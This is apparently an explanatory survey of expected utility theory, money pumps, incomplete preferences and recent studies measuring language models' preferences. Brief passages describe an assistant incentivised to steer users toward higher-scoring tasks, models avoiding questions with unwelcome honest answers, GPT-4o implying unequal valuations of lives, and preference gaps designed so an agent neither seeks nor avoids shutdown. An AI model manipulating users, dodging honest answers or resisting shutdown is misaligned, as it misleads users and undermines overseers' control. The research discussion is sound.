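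### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences, not how it chooses. For example, the two-square vacuum cleaner can act exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would without storing any utilities.

The theorem does not show that an agent ought to obey the axioms. If an agent breaks one, the theorem does not apply to it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that AI alignment researchers often treat such results as "coherence theorems" about rational agency. They either take the axioms for granted or defend them with separate arguments, the best known of which is the money pump.

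### A money pump with prices

Suppose a purchasing agent ranks three laptops by speed, battery life and lightness, and prefers one laptop to another if it ranks higher on at least two of these criteria.

| Laptop | Speed | Battery life | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

This sensible-looking rule makes the agent prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the agent would pay at least $10 to swap each option for the one it prefers, a trader can exploit the cycle.

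| Trade | Laptop afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | A | $100 |
| Swap A for C and pay $10 | C | $90 |
| Swap C for B and pay $10 | B | $80 |
| Swap B for A and pay $10 | A | $70 |

The agent now has its original laptop but $30 less, although it preferred the result of every trade to what it had before. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money.

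An agent that looks ahead can escape this trap. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance and any refusal ends the dealing. It can work out that it would end up with A and $70 if it accepted B, which it likes less than keeping C and $90. It therefore stops after one trade, with a laptop it prefers to the original. Philosophers have designed other sequences of offers to catch agents that look ahead, but these work only under further assumptions about how the agents reason.

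### Gaps between unlike goods

Completeness is harder to defend when an agent must weigh very different goods. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone deciding whether to migrate may be unable to say how political freedom compares with material security.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose a woman has an offer of a job in the city at $80,000 a year (A), and could exchange it for a job near her family at $60,000 (B). If she were indifferent between them, even a small cut in the city salary, say to $79,000 (call this offer A−), would make her prefer B. If she instead has a gap, meaning no preference between A and B, she may also have no preference between A− and B, although she prefers A to A−.

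A gap in her preferences can lead to a loss. She may trade job A for B because she does not consider B worse, then trade B for A− for the same reason. She now has the job she started with, at $1,000 a year less.

Unlike the laptop buyer, she had no positive reason to make either exchange. She can also avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has turned down A for B, she refuses A− and keeps B. She may end up with either A or B, but not with A−.

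### The dispute over coherence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 money-pump defence of the axioms the most extensive. He argues for completeness with a money pump, then uses completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence. If the argument for completeness fails, the other three lose a premise.

Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that the argument depends on how agents may respond to a series of offers, and that agents can avoid the loss by following the rule about options already turned down. Sami Petersen developed this reply into a formal choice rule the same year and showed that the rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

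A drawback of the rule is that it makes the agent's choice depend on its past. A second woman with the same preferences, who has B and was never offered A, may exchange B for A−, while the first woman may not, although they now face the same options. Gustafsson accepts a principle called decision-tree separability, under which what is rational at any point depends only on the options the agent can still reach. That principle rules out treating the two women differently.

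The principle is attractive when it stops people from being swayed by sunk costs, but here the past contains useful information. The first woman knows that taking A− would complete a series of exchanges that leaves her worse off than doing nothing, and it seems odd to call her irrational for using that knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that Thornley's and Petersen's replies seriously challenge separability. They add that many decision theorists require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without contradiction. The woman's preferences pass this test, since B could be placed above A, below A− or between them.

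The rule requires a reliable memory. An agent that forgets what it has turned down, as Mona may have forgotten its earlier orders for the café, can still make the losing exchange.

Gustafsson and Thornley also ask different questions. Gustafsson asks whether rationality requires the axioms, while Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will obey them and takes no position on Gustafsson's question. Even a sound argument that agents ought to be coherent would not settle whether engineers will build coherent agents. Adam Bales argued in 2023 that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have serious drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. One drawback is the computation required. Modibo Camara showed in 2022 that for many utility functions, agents cannot tractably compute choices that obey the axioms and have to maximise approximately instead.

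### Expected utility as a norm

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further than Thornley, arguing that expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It is unnecessary, they say, because rational agents can have gaps in their preferences, and insufficient because it doesn't determine which preferences are worth having. An agent can maximise the number of paper clips or the suffering of animals without violating the theory's axioms. Like Ortega and colleagues, they note that almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so calling a system a utility maximiser reveals little about what it will do.

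They see two advantages in building AI systems with gaps in their preferences. A system that serves people who have not decided between two goods would not have to decide for them. It might also be safer. Suppose a general-purpose assistant instead maximises its total score over all requests, earning 9 points for proofreading a letter well and 5 for completing a tax return (invented numbers). It would gain 4 points by persuading someone who needs a tax return to ask for proofreading instead. Giving it a separate scoring rule for each task doesn't remove this incentive, because it still adds up the scores.

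Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant should compare two outcomes only if they involve the same requests at the same times. It would still try to do each task well, but would have no preference about which tasks people set. The proposal builds on Thornley's idea of using gaps in an agent's preferences to make it neither seek nor avoid shutdown. A gap gives the assistant no reason either to manipulate the user or to refrain from doing so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it remains unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale.

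### Expected utility as a yardstick

Expected utility can be a good way to analyse decisions even if agents have no duty to maximise it. The best argument for using it this way is that inconsistent trade-offs waste things everyone agrees are valuable.

Suppose an AI system diagnoses the same disease at two hospitals. It flags patients whose chance of having the disease is above 33 per cent at the first hospital and above 5 per cent at the second. If it stopped flagging 100 patients at the second hospital who each have a 6 per cent chance, it would on average miss 6 more cases and avoid 94 false alarms. If it also started flagging 100 patients at the first who each have a 30 per cent chance, it would on average catch 30 more cases and cause 70 more false alarms. With both changes, it would on average catch 24 more cases and cause 24 fewer false alarms.

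This is an improvement however bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, as long as each kind of error matters equally at both hospitals. An analyst can detect the waste without supposing that the system calculates utilities. If a missed case costs c_FN and a false alarm costs c_FP, an expected-cost minimiser flags a patient with probability p of disease when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

The 33 per cent threshold corresponds to treating a missed case as about twice as bad as a false alarm, and the 5 per cent threshold to treating it as 19 times as bad.

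Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this approach to language models in four areas of medical diagnosis. They asked each model separately for the probability that a patient had a condition and for a decision, then worked out which penalties for errors best explained its decisions. A model could also defer the decision, which carried its own penalty. The models were substantially but not perfectly consistent. The estimated penalties still helped to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if it weighed errors differently. All the models struggled to adopt different penalties when instructed, and to describe the ones their decisions implied, so asking a model about its trade-offs is a poor substitute for measuring them.

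The standard works here because the errors are few and comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually put their values on one scale in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, but they object to assuming one scale for everything.

### Measuring what language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find such a scale in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and presented the outcomes in both orders. "Preference" here means a tendency to choose, and does not assume that the model feels anything.

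They fitted each model's answers with a mean utility μ and a variance σ² for every outcome, so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1, the model should choose the better one 76 per cent of the time.

A utility function fitted larger and more capable models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options produced cyclic preferences, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. The value a model gave to a lottery also came closer to the average value of its outcomes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as those of GPT-4o, whose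 answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The format does not let a model report a gap in its preferences. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, though it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as expressing indifference, and their models fit better when they treat it as a 50–50 choice. But a model with such a gap might answer the same way. Distinguishing a gap from indifference would require making one option slightly better and seeing whether that settled the choice, and a jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large for this test.

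### Rewording the question and changing the options

Critics have objected that such preferences depend on how the questions are asked. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a study by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on the method of questioning. Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this in GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and relabelled the options, and the resulting utilities remained highly correlated. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, at least for those two models. However, the correlation over hundreds of outcomes can be high even if outcomes of similar value switch places, because outcomes of very different value, such as an asteroid impact and a kayak, keep their order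 however the question is worded.

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the wording of the question but changed the options. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, ranging from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step series passed this test. Models usually did better when allowed to reason before answering, but larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

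| Model | Series passed without reasoning (%) | Series passed with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in a series counts as failure. A steadily rising curve fitted most series closely. The failures are still informative, because the models ordered the versions correctly in about 97 per cent of direct comparisons but did not follow that order consistently when choosing between a version and something else.

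Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random variation around a single ranking could explain inconsistent choices in seven models. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, independent random variation around one ranking implies that it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. In a dilemma about a runaway car, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

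Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. The laptop buyer's rankings by speed, battery life and lightness, for example, are each consistent but together produce a cycle. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models have absorbed the conflicting values of the many people who wrote their training text. Conflicting values can't be the whole explanation, because it also took several rankings to account for some models' answers about which American city has the larger population, where only one ranking is correct.

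An assistant that estimates its user's utility function faces a related problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge what a person would want in flights, apartments and hotels, including how much the person would pay. No single utility function could reproduce a model's answers.

### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

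Choosing between imaginary outcomes has no consequences for a model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models had fewer preference cycles when choosing which questions to answer, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. The same trend appeared for tasks from real occupations, but it largely disappeared when the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second.

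The models also showed preferences that nobody had obviously trained into them. They chose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also tended to avoid questions if an honest answer would be unwelcome.

A model's preferences might still have no influence on how well it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged best. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. Work done under a plain instruction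 to try hard beat work done under the usual prompt in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models were capable of doing better.

The result shows that a utility function can predict one kind of choice very well and still fail to predict behaviour in another setting. It does not prove that the models' preferences never affect their work, because the models may not have believed in the sponsor.

### Predicting a perfect maximiser

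Observers can fail to predict an agent's behaviour even when it maximises expected utility perfectly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent whose beliefs about the effects of its actions are entirely correct in its training environment, and assume that observers can see its inputs, decisions and the utility it obtains.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called the tablet and the injection. Forty per cent of patients have good blood pressure. The tablet works for half of these patients and the injection for all of them. Each treatment works for a third of the remaining patients. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient takes another drug that guarantees good blood pressure. It might seem obvious that the AI will choose the injection there.

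But the records do not show how patients who naturally have poor blood pressure would respond once a drug had improved it. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit the records equally well and lead to opposite choices. Their equations imply these success rates:

| Situation | Tablet | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| New clinic, under one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
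| New clinic, under the other set | 80% | 40% |

An observer who knows the AI's utility function and has unlimited records from training still cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one action. The observer assumes the worst about one treatment and the best about the other for patients whose response nobody has seen. In the example, the injection works for at least 40 per cent of patients at the new clinic, but the tablet could work for as many as 80 per cent, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90 per cent of the original patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the injection would work for at least 90 per cent and the tablet for at most 55 per cent, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose the injection. With these success rates, the observer can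 be certain whenever more than two thirds of the original patients have good blood pressure.

An agent's behaviour in training therefore predicts its behaviour elsewhere only if the conditions there were common enough in training. To predict behaviour in conditions that were rare or absent, an observer needs to know both what the agent wants and what it believes about cause and effect.
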